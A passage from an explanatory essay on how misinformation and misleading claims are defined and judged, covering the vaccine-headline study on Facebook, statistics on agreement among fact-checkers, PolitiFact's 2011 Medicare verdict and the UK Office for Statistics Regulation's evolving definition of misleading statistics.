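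A bigger limitation is that nobody in the survey judged an actual claim. The nine examples in Altay and colleagues' materials appendix are all broad categories, such as "Propaganda" and "Rumors". The 85% figure shows most of these experts accept misleading content as misinformation in principle, but they might still disagree about which claims are misleading.

### Whose judgment decides?

According to Altay and colleagues' demographics appendix, 126 of the experts placed themselves left of centre, 15 in the centre and seven slightly to the right. Critics of the broad definition worry about this kind of imbalance. Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024) argue in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation* that researchers without a reliable method for establishing truth will tend to call ideas misinformation because they object to them. A finding that some trait predicts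 belief in misinformation might then show only that the trait predicts belief in ideas the researchers dislike.

Uscinski and colleagues want anyone who calls content misleading to define the word and to show that the content misleads people. They add that it presumably hasn't misled the researchers. But researchers can see how content would mislead others without being misled themselves. When millions of people get a vaccine in the same few weeks, some will die soon afterwards by coincidence. A reader who thinks of this won't be misled by the Tribune headline, but can see how it would mislead a reader who doesn't.

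The demand for evidence is much harder to dismiss. *Misinformed about misinformation*, a commentary on the field, makes a milder version of that demand by asking researchers to be open about the assumptions they use to define content as misleading and a population as misled.

The same criticism applies to the narrow definition. Uscinski and colleagues point out that researchers who define misinformation as false information still have to say how they establish falsity, and that scientists and fact-checkers often disagree. They would rather describe content by a feature researchers can specify, such as "disputed by fact-checkers", and leave open whether it is false. A model could follow this advice by telling users who disputes a claim and why. But it should say plainly whether the tax bill raises taxes on the middle class, since anyone can check that by subtraction.

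The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, comes closer to defending the narrow definition outright. It argues that misleading information is "largely in the eye of the beholder", because a speaker could always have added more facts or weighed them differently. It says that a broad definition could make most human communication count as misinformation. It lists ten statements about the pandemic that people have called, or could call, misleading, including "COVID-19 justified the prolonged shutdown of schools" and "I got COVID-19 and it was no worse than the flu".

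Some of these examples are more persuasive than the general argument. The statement about schools is a value judgment, and calling it misinformation would take a side. The one about the flu may accurately describe someone's experience. But the list also includes "He got the COVID-19 vaccine then died 48 hours later—coincidence?", which invites readers to conclude that the vaccine caused his death. Surveys can test whether readers draw that conclusion, and medical evidence bears on whether it is true, so neither question is purely subjective. People must still judge how many readers have to be misled, and about what, before a claim counts as misinformation.

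Like the broad camp, the philosopher Dan Williams accepts that accurate information can mislead. In *The focus on misinformation leads to a profound misunderstanding* (2022), he argues that this focus distracts people from more important ways information can mislead. He thinks it also overlooks a competitive market that supplies social groups with rationalisations for the narratives they already favour. On this account, widening the definition would not help much, because the demand for these rationalisations would remain.

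*Disagreement as a way to study misinformation and its effects*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, cites later work by Williams and by Uscinski on a more specific worry about conflict of interest. Calling a claim "misinformation" condemns it, and identifying misinformation is partly subjective, so researchers who decide what counts also decide whom to condemn.

### Vaccine stories on Facebook

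The best evidence on how much harm accurate content can do comes from a 2024 paper in Science by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand. They studied stories about COVID-19 vaccines and used people's intention to get vaccinated as their measure of harm. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) sets out the method:

1. In randomized experiments, the researchers showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured the effect on their intention to get vaccinated.
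2. A separate group rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility and political leaning. Only one quality reliably predicted the effect, which was how strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine damaged people's health.
3. With crowd ratings and language-processing software, the researchers predicted the effect of all 13,206 vaccine-related links that Facebook users viewed widely in the first three months of 2021.
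4. They combined each prediction with the number of people who had viewed the link.

CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that stories fact-checkers had flagged as false did more damage per view, but hardly anyone saw them.

| | Flagged as misinformation | Unflagged and vaccine-sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.7 million, or 0.3% of 2.7 billion | Hundreds of millions |
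| Effect when viewed | Larger | Smaller |
| Estimated fall in vaccination intention per US Facebook user | 0.05 percentage points | 2.28 percentage points |

The unflagged stories therefore had about 46 times the estimated effect of the flagged ones. The Tribune headline drew 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories together. In an exploratory calculation, the researchers estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the sceptical content.

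These are predictions, and nobody observed who went on to get vaccinated. The 46-fold ratio is also partly a result of Facebook restricting the spread of stories that fact-checkers had marked as false. Without those restrictions, the gap would presumably have been smaller. So the result doesn't show that platforms can safely ignore outright falsehoods.

The 46-fold figure is also a flawed measure of misleading content. The unflagged stories were *vaccine-sceptical*, and a story can make people warier of a vaccine without misleading them, as an accurate report of a real side effect might. Watts, in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), describes the neglected danger as information that is "merely biased". The experiments measured whether headlines changed people's intentions, and framing can do that without giving anyone a false belief. Some of the 2.28 points surely came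 from misleading headlines, but the published comparison doesn't show how much.

### Why both camps can use the result

Supporters of a broad definition conclude from this finding that a narrow one misses most of the harm. Allen draws the same conclusion, saying that content moderation focuses on the most egregious falsehoods and may be a poor way to find the most harmful content. A moderator or model applying a narrow rule would have flagged the stories about microchips in vaccines but not the Tribune headline.

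The narrow camp can point out that the influential stories included true reports from respected newspapers. Whoever labels them would find it hard to say exactly what was false about the belief the Tribune headline produced. If readers concluded that the vaccine had killed the doctor, their belief was unsupported but has not been shown to be false, because a medical examiner later reported too little evidence to confirm or rule out that the vaccine had contributed. If they concluded that the vaccine was likely to kill healthy people like themselves, they were wrong, but that conclusion is further from what the text said. Allen, Watts and Rand call the conflict with free expression "an extremely challenging normative question with no straightforward solution".

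Political claims can be easier to judge than this one. Allen's example is the most popular story on Facebook before the 2020 US election, about military ballots found in the trash. The headline omitted the total, which was nine ballots, seven of them for Donald Trump. A reader who pictured thousands of discarded votes was mistaken, and stating the total corrects the mistake without requiring anyone to take a view on election security.

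In Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away 'Fake News'*, Allen and Rand propose reducing the role of personal judgment by using experiments on how content affects relevant beliefs to decide what counts as misleading. This is close to what Uscinski and colleagues ask for. Researchers would still have to choose which beliefs are relevant, but critics could see that choice and repeat the test with other beliefs. Allen and Rand concede that work on misleading content is much more open to charges of bias than work on obvious falsehoods.

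Those charges led Representative Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, to investigate whether misinformation researchers had colluded with companies and government agencies to silence conservatives, the Pulitzer Center reports. He often targeted the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that has since stopped its rapid work on election misinformation. Renée DiResta, its former research manager, called the investigation "baseless and retaliatory".

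*Contesting Authority to Adjudicate Misinformation* (2025) treats the controversy as a struggle over who may set the rules of public debate. "Incumbents" in government, universities and the media regard misinformation as a technical problem for experts. "Challengers", mostly on the populist right, reject the incumbents' authority. "Skeptics", mostly academics, share the incumbents' commitment to liberal democracy but doubt their methods and neutrality. The article cites Uscinski and Williams for the skeptics' position.

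Limiting misinformation to false claims would probably not have protected researchers from accusations of partisanship. In a study of Facebook during the 2020 election, conservatives made up most of the audience for 97% of the posts linking to stories that fact-checkers had rated false. Many conservatives see such a result as partisan, even though it concerns only alleged falsehoods. The result also doesn't mean that conservatives are more gullible. When the psychologist Jay Van Bavel showed people invented scandals about both parties, Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to believe the ones about their opponents.

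### Studying disagreement instead

*Disagreement as a way to study misinformation and its effects* proposes avoiding the question of what counts as misinformation by studying disagreement, meaning conflicting attitudes and beliefs, which researchers can do without deciding who is right. It proposes this because the supposed effects of misinformation that worry people, such as polarization and vaccine refusal, depend on values, identity and trust as well as on false beliefs. It compares this approach to that of parents who may not focus on which of their arguing children is correct.

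Disagreement is also easier to measure by machine. The article uses software to count negative language in letters to the editor of The New York Times from 1950 to 2022, and reports a rise in disagreement since 2006. It acknowledges that there is no independent record of misinformation's effects to check this against. Negative language is a rough proxy for disagreement, since readers can write angry letters about something that almost everybody deplores.

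The article says that it isn't relativist and that not all positions in a disagreement are equal. It suggests that platforms add notes to conflicting posts, and that these notes appeal to shared goals such as saving lives. But the approach can't detect a deception that everybody believes. If both parties' voters come to believe that a typical household will save about $3,450, there is no conflict to measure. A family that budgets for $3,450 and receives $500 is harmed even if nobody disputed the figure, contrary to the article's claim that misinformation's effects require disagreement. The method would be much better at finding contested characterizations, because people do argue about those.

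### The five claims about the tax bill

A model needs some rule for deciding which claims to flag, and the definitions give different results for the hypothetical bill.

| Claim | Narrow definition | Broad definition | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It raises taxes on the middle class" | Flag | Flag | Registers if people dispute it |
| "Every household gets a cut" | Leave alone | Usually leave alone | Probably little to register |
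| "The average household saves $3,450" | Leave alone, if "average" means the mean | Flag | Missed if everybody believes it |
| "Most of the money goes to the top tenth" | Leave alone | Depends on how much context the model expects | Registers if people dispute its relevance |
| "It's a tax cut for the rich" | Leave alone | Depends on what the model takes it to imply | Registers strongly |

The narrow rule gives a clear answer on every line but lets through the claim most likely to cost a voter money. The broad rule catches that claim but is unstable on the last two. A model that treats any missing context as misleading could flag "Most of the money goes to the top tenth" for not mentioning the other ninety households, and could just as easily flag "Every household gets a cut" for not mentioning the top tenth. If it flagged one party's claims for missing context more often than the other's,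 it would be doing what Uscinski and colleagues fear.

A committee of the US National Academies took a middle position in defining misinformation about science. As one of its members explains in *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Misinformation?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the definition covers information that "asserts or implies" claims inconsistent with the science. The same definition would work for claims about the tax bill, with the bill's own figures as the evidence. To flag a claim, the model would have to write down what the claim implies and show that this is false. It would flag "A typical household saves about $3,450" on that basis. It would not flag the claims about the top tenth and "the rich" unless there is evidence that readers take them to mean that nobody else gains.

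The rule must also specify how much text to judge at once. The committee's report, the National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025), calls it an open question whether to identify misinformation in single claims or in whole narratives. For example, a leaflet could make six accurate points about what the ten richest households gain and never mention the $500. A model that checked it one sentence at a time would not flag any of it, but many readers would finish the leaflet believing that they will get nothing.

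## How far do professional fact-checkers agree on slanted claims?

Unlike the experts in the misinformation survey, professional fact-checkers judge actual claims every day and publish the results, often with a rating. PolitiFact, an American fact-checker, has six ratings: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire. The Washington Post's Fact Checker gives claims one to four Pinocchios.

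Slanted claims tend to fall in the middle of these scales. PolitiFact uses Half True for partly accurate statements with key omissions, and the Post gives one Pinocchio for "omissions and exaggerations, but no outright falsehoods" (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023, *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*). If two organisations know the same facts about a claim and still rate it differently, it's hard to say which rating a model should have given.

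### How much of the agreement is luck?

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the Post's Fact Checker on statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential race. The two sites agreed fairly often on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less often on statements in the range of Half True and Mostly False. According to *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025), Lim found 77 claims that both sites had checked among 1,503 fact-checks, and the ratings matched on 49 of them (64%).

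Two sites that handed out ratings at random would also match sometimes. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The Washington Stand, a conservative news site, reports that Lim used a five-point scale and calculated a kappa of 0.47. Since observed agreement was 49 ÷ 77, or 0.636, the formula also gives the chance agreement:

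chance agreement = (0.636 − 0.47) ÷ (1 − 0.47) ≈ 0.31

Luck alone would have produced about 24 matches. The sites also matched on 25 of the remaining 53 claims, or 47%. If both sites had used all five ratings equally often, chance agreement would have been only 0.20. It would reach the 0.31 found here if, for example, each site rated half the claims False and divided the rest evenly among the other four ratings (0.5² + 4 × 0.125² ≈ 0.31).

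PolitiFact and the Post chose their own claims and worked separately. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) ran a more controlled comparison in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, giving three professional fact-checkers the same 207 news articles, which Facebook's software had flagged as worth checking. Each fact-checker researched every article and classified it as true, misleading or false, or said they couldn't tell. All three gave the same verdict on 49.3% of the articles, two agreed on 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%.

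An average pair of these fact-checkers therefore agreed on about 63% of articles (49.3% plus a third of 42.0%), almost the same as in Lim's study. Their kappa was lower, at 0.38, because they had fewer verdicts to choose from and so would have agreed more often by chance, about 41% of the time by the same formula.

Allen and colleagues also had the fact-checkers score each article on several aspects of accuracy, and the fact-checkers agreed less on the political articles. The average correlation between their scores was 0.56 for the 109 political articles and 0.69 for the 98 non-political ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell together perfectly.

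Some researchers resolve disagreement among fact-checkers by using the most common verdict. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) did this in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, for which they sent articles to six professional fact-checkers. They offered "false or misleading" as a single option, which was reasonable for a study of search engines, but we can't tell from the verdicts whether fact-checkers agree on the difference between false and misleading.

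Agreement can be low even when there are only two options. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, asked expert evaluators to verify claims with a yes-or-no verdict. Their agreement was 0.47 on one set of claims and 0.39 on another, measured by alpha, which corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Experts who knew every relevant speech could still disagree about whether the evidence supports "most".

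Some of the disagreement in *NewsBench* probably came from oversights. A fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the experts had marked true and an AI judge had flagged as false. In 60% of cases, the AI judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, although some remained.

### Finding an error and grading it

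Other comparisons make fact-checkers look far more consistent. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* covers claims in campaign advertisements that at least two of FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and the Post had checked. There were 53 such claims in 2008 and 97 in 2012, and agreement was between 95% and 100% for every combination of fact-checkers. The 95% figure reflects one disagreement in 19 claims. FactCheck.org doesn't grade claims, so agreement here means reaching similar conclusions, which is easier than choosing the same point on a scale.

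Markowitz and colleagues studied both kinds of agreement, using statements from Donald Trump's first presidency. On the 109 statements that both sites graded, PolitiFact's ratings and the Post's Pinocchios correlated at only 0.45. The sites agreed almost perfectly on statements that PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire, but the Post's grades for Half True statements looked nearly random. When Trump claimed to have won awards for environmental protection, the Post gave him four Pinocchios. PolitiFact rated the claim Half True because he had once received an award for donating land in New York State after failing to build a golf course there.

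Markowitz and colleagues report almost complete agreement on whether statements were false at all. Of 64 statements that PolitiFact rated True or Mostly True, only one was in the Post's database of Trump's false and misleading claims. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the database left out anything with fewer than two Pinocchios. A statement might be missing because the Post found it accurate, gave it one Pinocchio or never checked it. A separate test used 100 of PolitiFact's fact-checks of Trump. FactCheck.org had checked 21 of the same statements, and Snopes, a site best known for investigating rumours, had checked eight. The fact-checkers never disagreed about whether these statements were true, but the samples are small.

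The four researchers also checked ten of the statements without looking at the published verdicts. They all agreed on eight. On each of the other two, one researcher believed the statement was false but thought the evidence was too ambiguous to say so. Evidently, people can agree about what is probably true but differ on how much proof a verdict needs.

The largest comparison is by Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*. They used software to find claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked between 2016 and 2022. Of 749 matched claims, 521 (69.6%) had the same rating. The researchers then read the other 228 to find out why the ratings differed.

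| Reason for the difference | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes has extra ratings, such as Miscaptioned and Satire | 98 |
| The sites focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but differed in a key detail | 57 |
| Snopes rated the claim Unproven and PolitiFact rated it False, because of timing | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

The only contradiction was about Ben Carson, a Republican politician who had written that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Both sites checked whether he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes thought "anyone" referred to them and rated the claim Mostly True, while PolitiFact thought the word could include any American and rated the claim Mostly False.

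Only one contradiction in 749 claims is impressive, but that count depends on how a contradiction is defined. It's fair to exclude the 57 pairs that were not really the same claim, which raises the agreement rate to 75% (521 of 692). The 59 differences in focus are harder to dismiss, because disputes over slanted claims are often entirely about how much weight to give a particular fact. For instance, both sites knew that members of Congress had not raised their own salaries by 21%. Snopes rated the claim False, but PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because a spending bill had increased the budgets for members' offices.

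### Why the studies can all be right

| Fact-checkers | Sample | What the study compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact and the Post | 77 claims | Ratings on a five-point scale | 64% alike, kappa 0.47 |
| Snopes and PolitiFact | 749 claims | Published ratings | 70% alike, one contradiction |
| PolitiFact and the Post | 109 Trump statements | Degree of falsehood | Correlation 0.45 |
| Three professionals | 207 articles | Four possible verdicts | 49% unanimous, kappa 0.38 |
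| FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and the Post | 150 claims in advertisements | Overall conclusions | 95–100% alike |

These results are compatible, mainly because finding an error is easier than deciding how much it matters. Suppose two fact-checkers investigate the claim that the average household saves $3,450 under the hypothetical tax bill, and both find that the mean saving is $3,450 and the median is $500. One rates the claim Half True because the figure is correct, and the other rates it Mostly False because most readers will expect to save far more than they would. The two would agree in a study that compared their conclusions but disagree in one that compared their ratings.

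Longer rating scales also account for some of the disagreement, since they give fact-checkers more ways to differ. When Lee and colleagues combined True with Mostly True and False with Mostly False, agreement between Snopes and PolitiFact rose only from 69.6% to 74.2%, partly because Snopes's extra labels still had no equivalent at PolitiFact.

Percentage agreement and kappa can also differ widely for the same set of verdicts. If two organisations each found an error in 95% of the claims they checked, and agreed on 95% of claims, they would agree on 90.5% by chance (0.95² + 0.05²). Their kappa would be (0.95 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47, the same as in Lim's study, even though they disagreed on only 5% of claims. High chance agreement could also partly explain the low alphas in *NewsBench* if most of the claims were true.

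PolitiFact's exact ratings are therefore a doubtful standard for grading a model. A model that chooses Half True where PolitiFact chose Mostly False may have found all the same facts, and the Post might well have agreed with the model. Such differences in judgment would not explain a model rating a Pants on Fire claim True.

### Which claims fact-checkers choose

Fact-checkers mostly investigate claims that already look doubtful. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) analyses 214,646 fact-checks in 51 languages, published between 2019 and 2024. About 76.3% of the verdicts were false or misleading, 19.4% were in between and 4.3% were true. The analysis counts "Misleading" as false but puts "Missing Context" and "Half True" in the middle group, although many half-truths could be given any of these labels.

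When choosing statements to check, PolitiFact asks whether a statement contains a verifiable fact, seems misleading or wrong, is significant, is likely to spread, and would make a typical person wonder if it is true. These questions are sensible for a newsroom with limited time, but they leave a lot to editors' judgment. Lee and colleagues found that Snopes confirmed a claim as true or mostly true in 28.65% of its articles, compared with 10.95% for PolitiFact.

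Different organisations also rarely check the same claims. Lim found that only about one statement in ten had a fact-check from both sites. Altuncu and colleagues collected English-language fact-checks from 39 organisations and found that more than one organisation had checked just 2,977 of the 113,762 distinct claims (2.6%). Their software probably missed some matches because they set a strict threshold for treating two claims as the same.

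The agreement studies cover a small and unusual part of fact-checkers' work. A claim that several organisations check is probably prominent, and may be more blatantly false than most. A second organisation seems less likely to check half-truths. The Post's database was missing 35% of the Trump statements that PolitiFact rated Half True, compared with about 20% of those PolitiFact rated lower.

Fact-checkers can disagree more about which claims to check than about how to rate them. Lee and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Marietta, Barker and Bowser that looked at how PolitiFact, the Post and FactCheck.org handled three disputed subjects. The fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists and disagreed about the consequences of the national debt. Only PolitiFact had assessed claims about the influence of racism, so its ratings could not be compared with the others'.

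Because fact-checkers choose which claims to check, it is also risky to judge politicians by their total ratings. If one party's claims receive more False ratings, that party may be less honest, or fact-checkers may have picked more of its weak claims. A model trained on these totals could learn to rate that party's claims as less credible before weighing any evidence.

### "Republicans voted to end Medicare"

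Medicare is the US government's health insurance programme, mainly for people over 65. In April 2011, the Republican majority in the House of Representatives passed a budget by Representative Paul Ryan that would have changed Medicare radically. Anyone aged 55 or older would have kept the existing system, in which the government pays medical bills. From 2022, new beneficiaries would have received a payment towards private insurance. Insurers would have had to accept every applicant and charge people of the same age the same price.

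The payments would have covered less than Medicare did, and the Congressional Budget Office, which analyses legislation for Congress, expected most elderly people to pay more under the plan. The office estimated that by 2030 a typical 65-year-old would pay 68% of what their care would cost under private insurance, according to a passage quoted by McCanne, a doctor who criticised PolitiFact's verdict.

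Four days after the vote, the Democrats' House campaign committee released an advertisement saying "Republicans voted to end Medicare". It showed an elderly man who had to work as a stripper to pay his medical bills. In a video by a liberal group, an actor made up to look like Ryan tipped an elderly woman's wheelchair over a cliff.

PolitiFact rated versions of the claim False or Pants on Fire nine times, and in December its editors named it the Lie of the Year. Adair and Holan (2011), in *Lie of the Year 2011*, gave three reasons. Democrats had ignored that the plan would not affect people already on Medicare or due to join it in the next ten years. They had used words like "end" and "kill" for a programme that would still exist in a privatised form. And they had illustrated the attack with people who were obviously too old to be affected. PolitiFact had rated the claim that the plan would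 "privatize" Medicare Mostly True.

Many liberals thought the original claim was true. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is the 'Lie of the Year' about ending Medicare actually true?* (2011), the economist Paul Krugman argues that the new scheme would have kept Medicare's name but been little like a system that guarantees essential care. *PolitiFact Goes Post-Modern* (2011), from the left-leaning think tank CEPR, objects that nothing guaranteed the payments would be large enough to buy adequate insurance. Jed Lewison of the liberal site Daily Kos imagined the government replacing the FBI with vouchers for private detectives. By PolitiFact's logic, he wrote, nobody could say the FBI had ended as long as the office issuing the vouchers kept the name.

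Jacobson (2011), in *Mailbag*, reports that PolitiFact received about 1,500 e-mails, nearly all critical. One reader accused its staff of being terrified of looking partisan. PolitiFact's readers had ranked the claim third in a poll for the year's worst falsehood. The winner was a Republican claim that the economic stimulus had created "zero jobs". Adair (2011) explained that the title goes to the falsehood with the most impact on political discourse, so a Lie of the Year need not be a lie in the ordinary sense, though few people who see the headline will know that.

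PolitiFact's best defence was that other fact-checkers agreed. The Post said it was untrue that Republicans were trying to "kill" Medicare. FactCheck.org said the programme "would not end", and in *Democrats' 'End Medicare' Whopper, Again* (2012) it recalled listing the claim among its worst "Whoppers of 2011". PolitiFact explained in 2012 that it had objected to black-and-white words and missing qualifiers. When Ryan said it had condemned the phrase "ending the Medicare guarantee", PolitiFact replied that it had judged a different claim.

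Chalmers's elimination test involves restating the dispute without the contested words, here "end" and "Medicare". Both sides could then accept that the government would stop paying future retirees' medical bills and would help them buy private insurance instead. They disagreed about whether such a programme would still be Medicare. The plan kept Medicare if the word means federal help with health costs in old age, but ended it for everyone then under 55 if it means that the government pays the bills. This part of the claim looks like a contested characterization, and Krugman's reading of it is at least as natural as PolitiFact's.

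The advertisements are much harder to defend. A 75-year-old who watched the woman in the wheelchair go over the cliff could easily and wrongly conclude that her own coverage was in danger. PolitiFact was right to object to that. But its headline condemned the sentence "Republicans voted to end Medicare", which a careful speaker could have used while explaining exactly who would lose what.

### Can fact-checkers check an ambiguous claim?

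Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, argued that fact-checkers often treat political disputes as if the facts were unambiguous. They criticised fact-checkers for rating predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events have happened, and for giving a single rating to a statement that contains several facts. If a politician makes five claims and the statement is rated Half True, readers can't tell which claims were wrong. Uscinski and Butler also objected to calling inaccurate statements lies, since there is rarely evidence of what the speaker intended.

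Uscinski and Butler accept that a fact-checker must sometimes combine several claims to put a statement in context. But they conclude that the resulting judgment is highly subjective, because people in politics legitimately disagree about which context is relevant. For example, one person might compare households' tax cuts in dollars, and another might compare them as a share of income.

Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied to critics of fact-checking that their sample included outlets that don't check facts regularly or consistently, and that they had generalised too far from anecdotes. She presented a study in which fact-checkers were highly consistent with one another, and argued that fact-checkers have an important role as long as unambiguous deception continues. She answered the complaint about how they select claims by saying that their main purpose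 is to inform people about particular statements, not to show who lies most.

Uscinski (2015) said in his rejoinder, *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, that agreement doesn't establish accuracy, because fact-checkers might agree due to shared political biases. The Medicare verdict partly supports him. Three leading organisations reached the same conclusion, which an agreement study would count as a success, but their agreement didn't settle what "Medicare" means. They also may not have reached that conclusion independently, since PolitiFact listed articles by the other two among its sources.

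The case is poor evidence of a simple liberal bias, though, because the verdict went against Democrats. Altuncu and colleagues used a language model to classify the articles from the 39 organisations in their collection by political slant. It placed more organisations on the left than on the right, but the researchers don't regard the scores as decisive. A left-leaning tone also doesn't show that a verdict is wrong.

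Shared bias seems unlikely to explain why fact-checkers agree on claims that anyone can check against a public record. Uscinski's objection is much stronger for causal claims, forecasts and disputed labels, which outsiders can't check this way.

Nieminen and Sankari (2021), in *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks*, measured how common some of these problems are. In a random sample of 858 of PolitiFact's fact-checks, 279 (33%) gave one rating to a statement containing several claims. In 92 (11%), the claim was uncheckable by the researchers' criteria, for example because it was vague or about the future. They judged that PolitiFact had generally done well. These figures suggest that the faults Uscinski and Butler identified are real but don't discredit most of PolitiFact's work.

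Refusing to check anything ambiguous would cause problems too, because it would reward politicians for strategic ambiguity, which Lim suggests may already hinder fact-checkers. Nieminen and Sankari recommend splitting a statement into its separate claims and rating each one. If a statement makes a misleading comparison between two correct figures, the fact-checker can rate the comparison separately, so that readers don't doubt the figures.

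For the Medicare advertisements, a fact-checker could have rated "The plan replaces direct payment of medical bills with help towards private insurance for people now under 55" True and "Current retirees will lose their coverage" False. The fact-checker would then only need to explain the two meanings of "ending Medicare", without rating whether the change amounted to that.

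## What tests do regulators and courts use for misleading statements?

Unlike fact-checkers, who can decline to rate an awkward claim, some public bodies have to rule on accurate statements that may mislead, and give reasons that the losing side can challenge. Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) has been unusually open in writing about how it does this. OSR is the regulatory arm of the UK Statistics Authority and is independent of ministers. It mostly oversees how government bodies produce official statistics, but it also comments when politicians misuse them. It relies mainly on publicity, publishing a letter or statement that explains what the figures show and often asking the speaker to change the wording.

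### How OSR's definition changed

The Office for Statistics Regulation first tried to define "misleading" in May 2020, with advice from Jenny Saul, the philosopher who distinguished lying from misleading. Its paper *Misleadingness* (2020) reviews three approaches and finds fault with all of them.

One was a grid that scores a statement for materiality (roughly, how much it matters) and for the speaker's intention. If a justice minister once got a growth figure wrong in a television interview, the statement would score low on both, and OSR would do nothing. If the same minister used selective figures on the courts' past performance in a prepared speech about overhauling them, OSR would respond publicly. But intention is hard to establish, and the grid is only useful once somebody has worked out that the statement is misleading.

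Another approach was to look at the effect on the audience. In an invented example, a minister says that court cases took three weeks on average in 2010 and now take up to ten. But the courts used to count only time spent in court, and now count the total time a case takes. Measured the same way, the rise was from nine weeks to ten. OSR would ask whether the minister's statement fairly reflects the statistics, and whether a reasonable listener would think differently after learning about the change in method. It could rarely be sure what listeners would think without surveying the public before and after every speech.

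The last approach was a list of nine practices that had caused problems in past cases, such as picking convenient points from a time series, choosing one metric when related metrics support a different conclusion, and overstating a causal link. An outsider can spot most of these without knowing what the speaker intended. OSR combined the three approaches in a single definition, which it has since revised twice.

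| Version | When a use of statistics is misleading | What OSR compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | It is likely to give "a reasonable person" an unsupported belief | "the full statistical evidence" |
| 2021 | It is likely to give "audiences" an unsupported belief | "the relevant statistical evidence" |
| Present | It communicates an unsupported "descriptive statement", despite being otherwise accurate | "the wider relevant statistical evidence" |

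All three versions apply only to questions of "significant public interest".

The 2021 revision followed a seminar with Saul, other philosophers, the broadcasting regulator Ofcom and the Advertising Standards Authority. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Misleadingness* (2021) reports that the regulators and philosophers agreed that judging intention is difficult, subjective and likely to cause needless controversy. OSR therefore dropped intention but kept some of the observable facts it had used as proxies for it. When deciding how strongly to respond, it still considers whether the speaker repeated the claim, prepared it in advance, has formal responsibility for the subject and has a high public profile. It also added two practices to its list: putting too much weight on the newest data and relying on incomplete data, such as early results from a trial.

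The 2021 definition helped OSR judge cases more consistently, but complaints were increasingly about accurate figures that still gave a picture the wider evidence did not support. Rohan adds in *To mislead or not to mislead*, a presentation for OSR, that missing context had become a more common problem than unpublished figures. In 2023, OSR asked Kyle Adams, a doctoral student of Saul's, to review the definition.

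The Office for Statistics Regulation's *What does OSR think about misleadingness?* sets out Adams's three main criticisms. The first is that public interest is a reason to intervene, not part of what "misleading" means, since a claim that fools a small audience about a minor matter still misleads them. OSR agreed, but kept the reference to public interest in its definition because it uses the definition to decide when to act.

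The second criticism was that people's beliefs include value judgments. Suppose statistics show that offices with pink sticky notes have higher staff turnover. Two audiences may both conclude that the notes cause turnover, but one wants to ban them and the other, which thinks turnover is healthy, wants to buy more. Statistics alone can't support or undermine either policy. Adams suggested that OSR consider only descriptive beliefs, about what is the case. (The example is slightly unfortunate, because the belief that sticky notes *cause* turnover is descriptive and also unsupported. Overstated causation is on OSR's own list.)

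Adams also asked who "audiences" were. A physicist who says that a vacuum sucks in air will not mislead other physicists, who know that the surrounding pressure pushes the air in, but might mislead everyone else. OSR responded by removing the audience from the definition and using "a reasonable person" to help it judge cases and explain its decisions.

This makes the definition look more objective than it is, because OSR still has to decide what a sentence communicates, and that can differ between readers. The present wording is an improvement mainly because it separates the statement from the evidence, so a critic can see which of the two is in dispute.

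### "Debt is falling"

OSR's main case study concerns Rishi Sunak, who as prime minister said in 2023 that "debt is falling" and that "we have indeed reduced debt". An MP complained that official figures did not support this. The Office for Statistics Regulation handled the complaint roughly as follows:

1. **It confirmed the words.** Sunak had made the claims as the MP reported them.
2. **It looked for evidence on both sides.** An upward revision to GDP, the size of the economy, had lowered the debt ratio in the most recent months. But the ratio was still 97.8% in October 2023, and the official forecast from March showed it falling only between 2024–25 and 2028–29.
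3. **It listed what the claim could mean.** "Debt" might include or exclude the Bank of England and public sector banks, and might be in cash or as a share of GDP. "Falling" might refer to the last month, the last decade or a forecast. The claim might also be about all changes in debt or only those due to government policy.
4. **It chose the ordinary reading.** OSR judged that the average person in the street would think either that debt was already falling or that the government's decisions had lowered it.
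5. **It compared that reading with the evidence.** OSR concluded that neither was the case.
6. **It replied in public.** It called the claims a source of confusion that may have damaged trust, and said ministers should consider how someone with little specialist knowledge would understand them.

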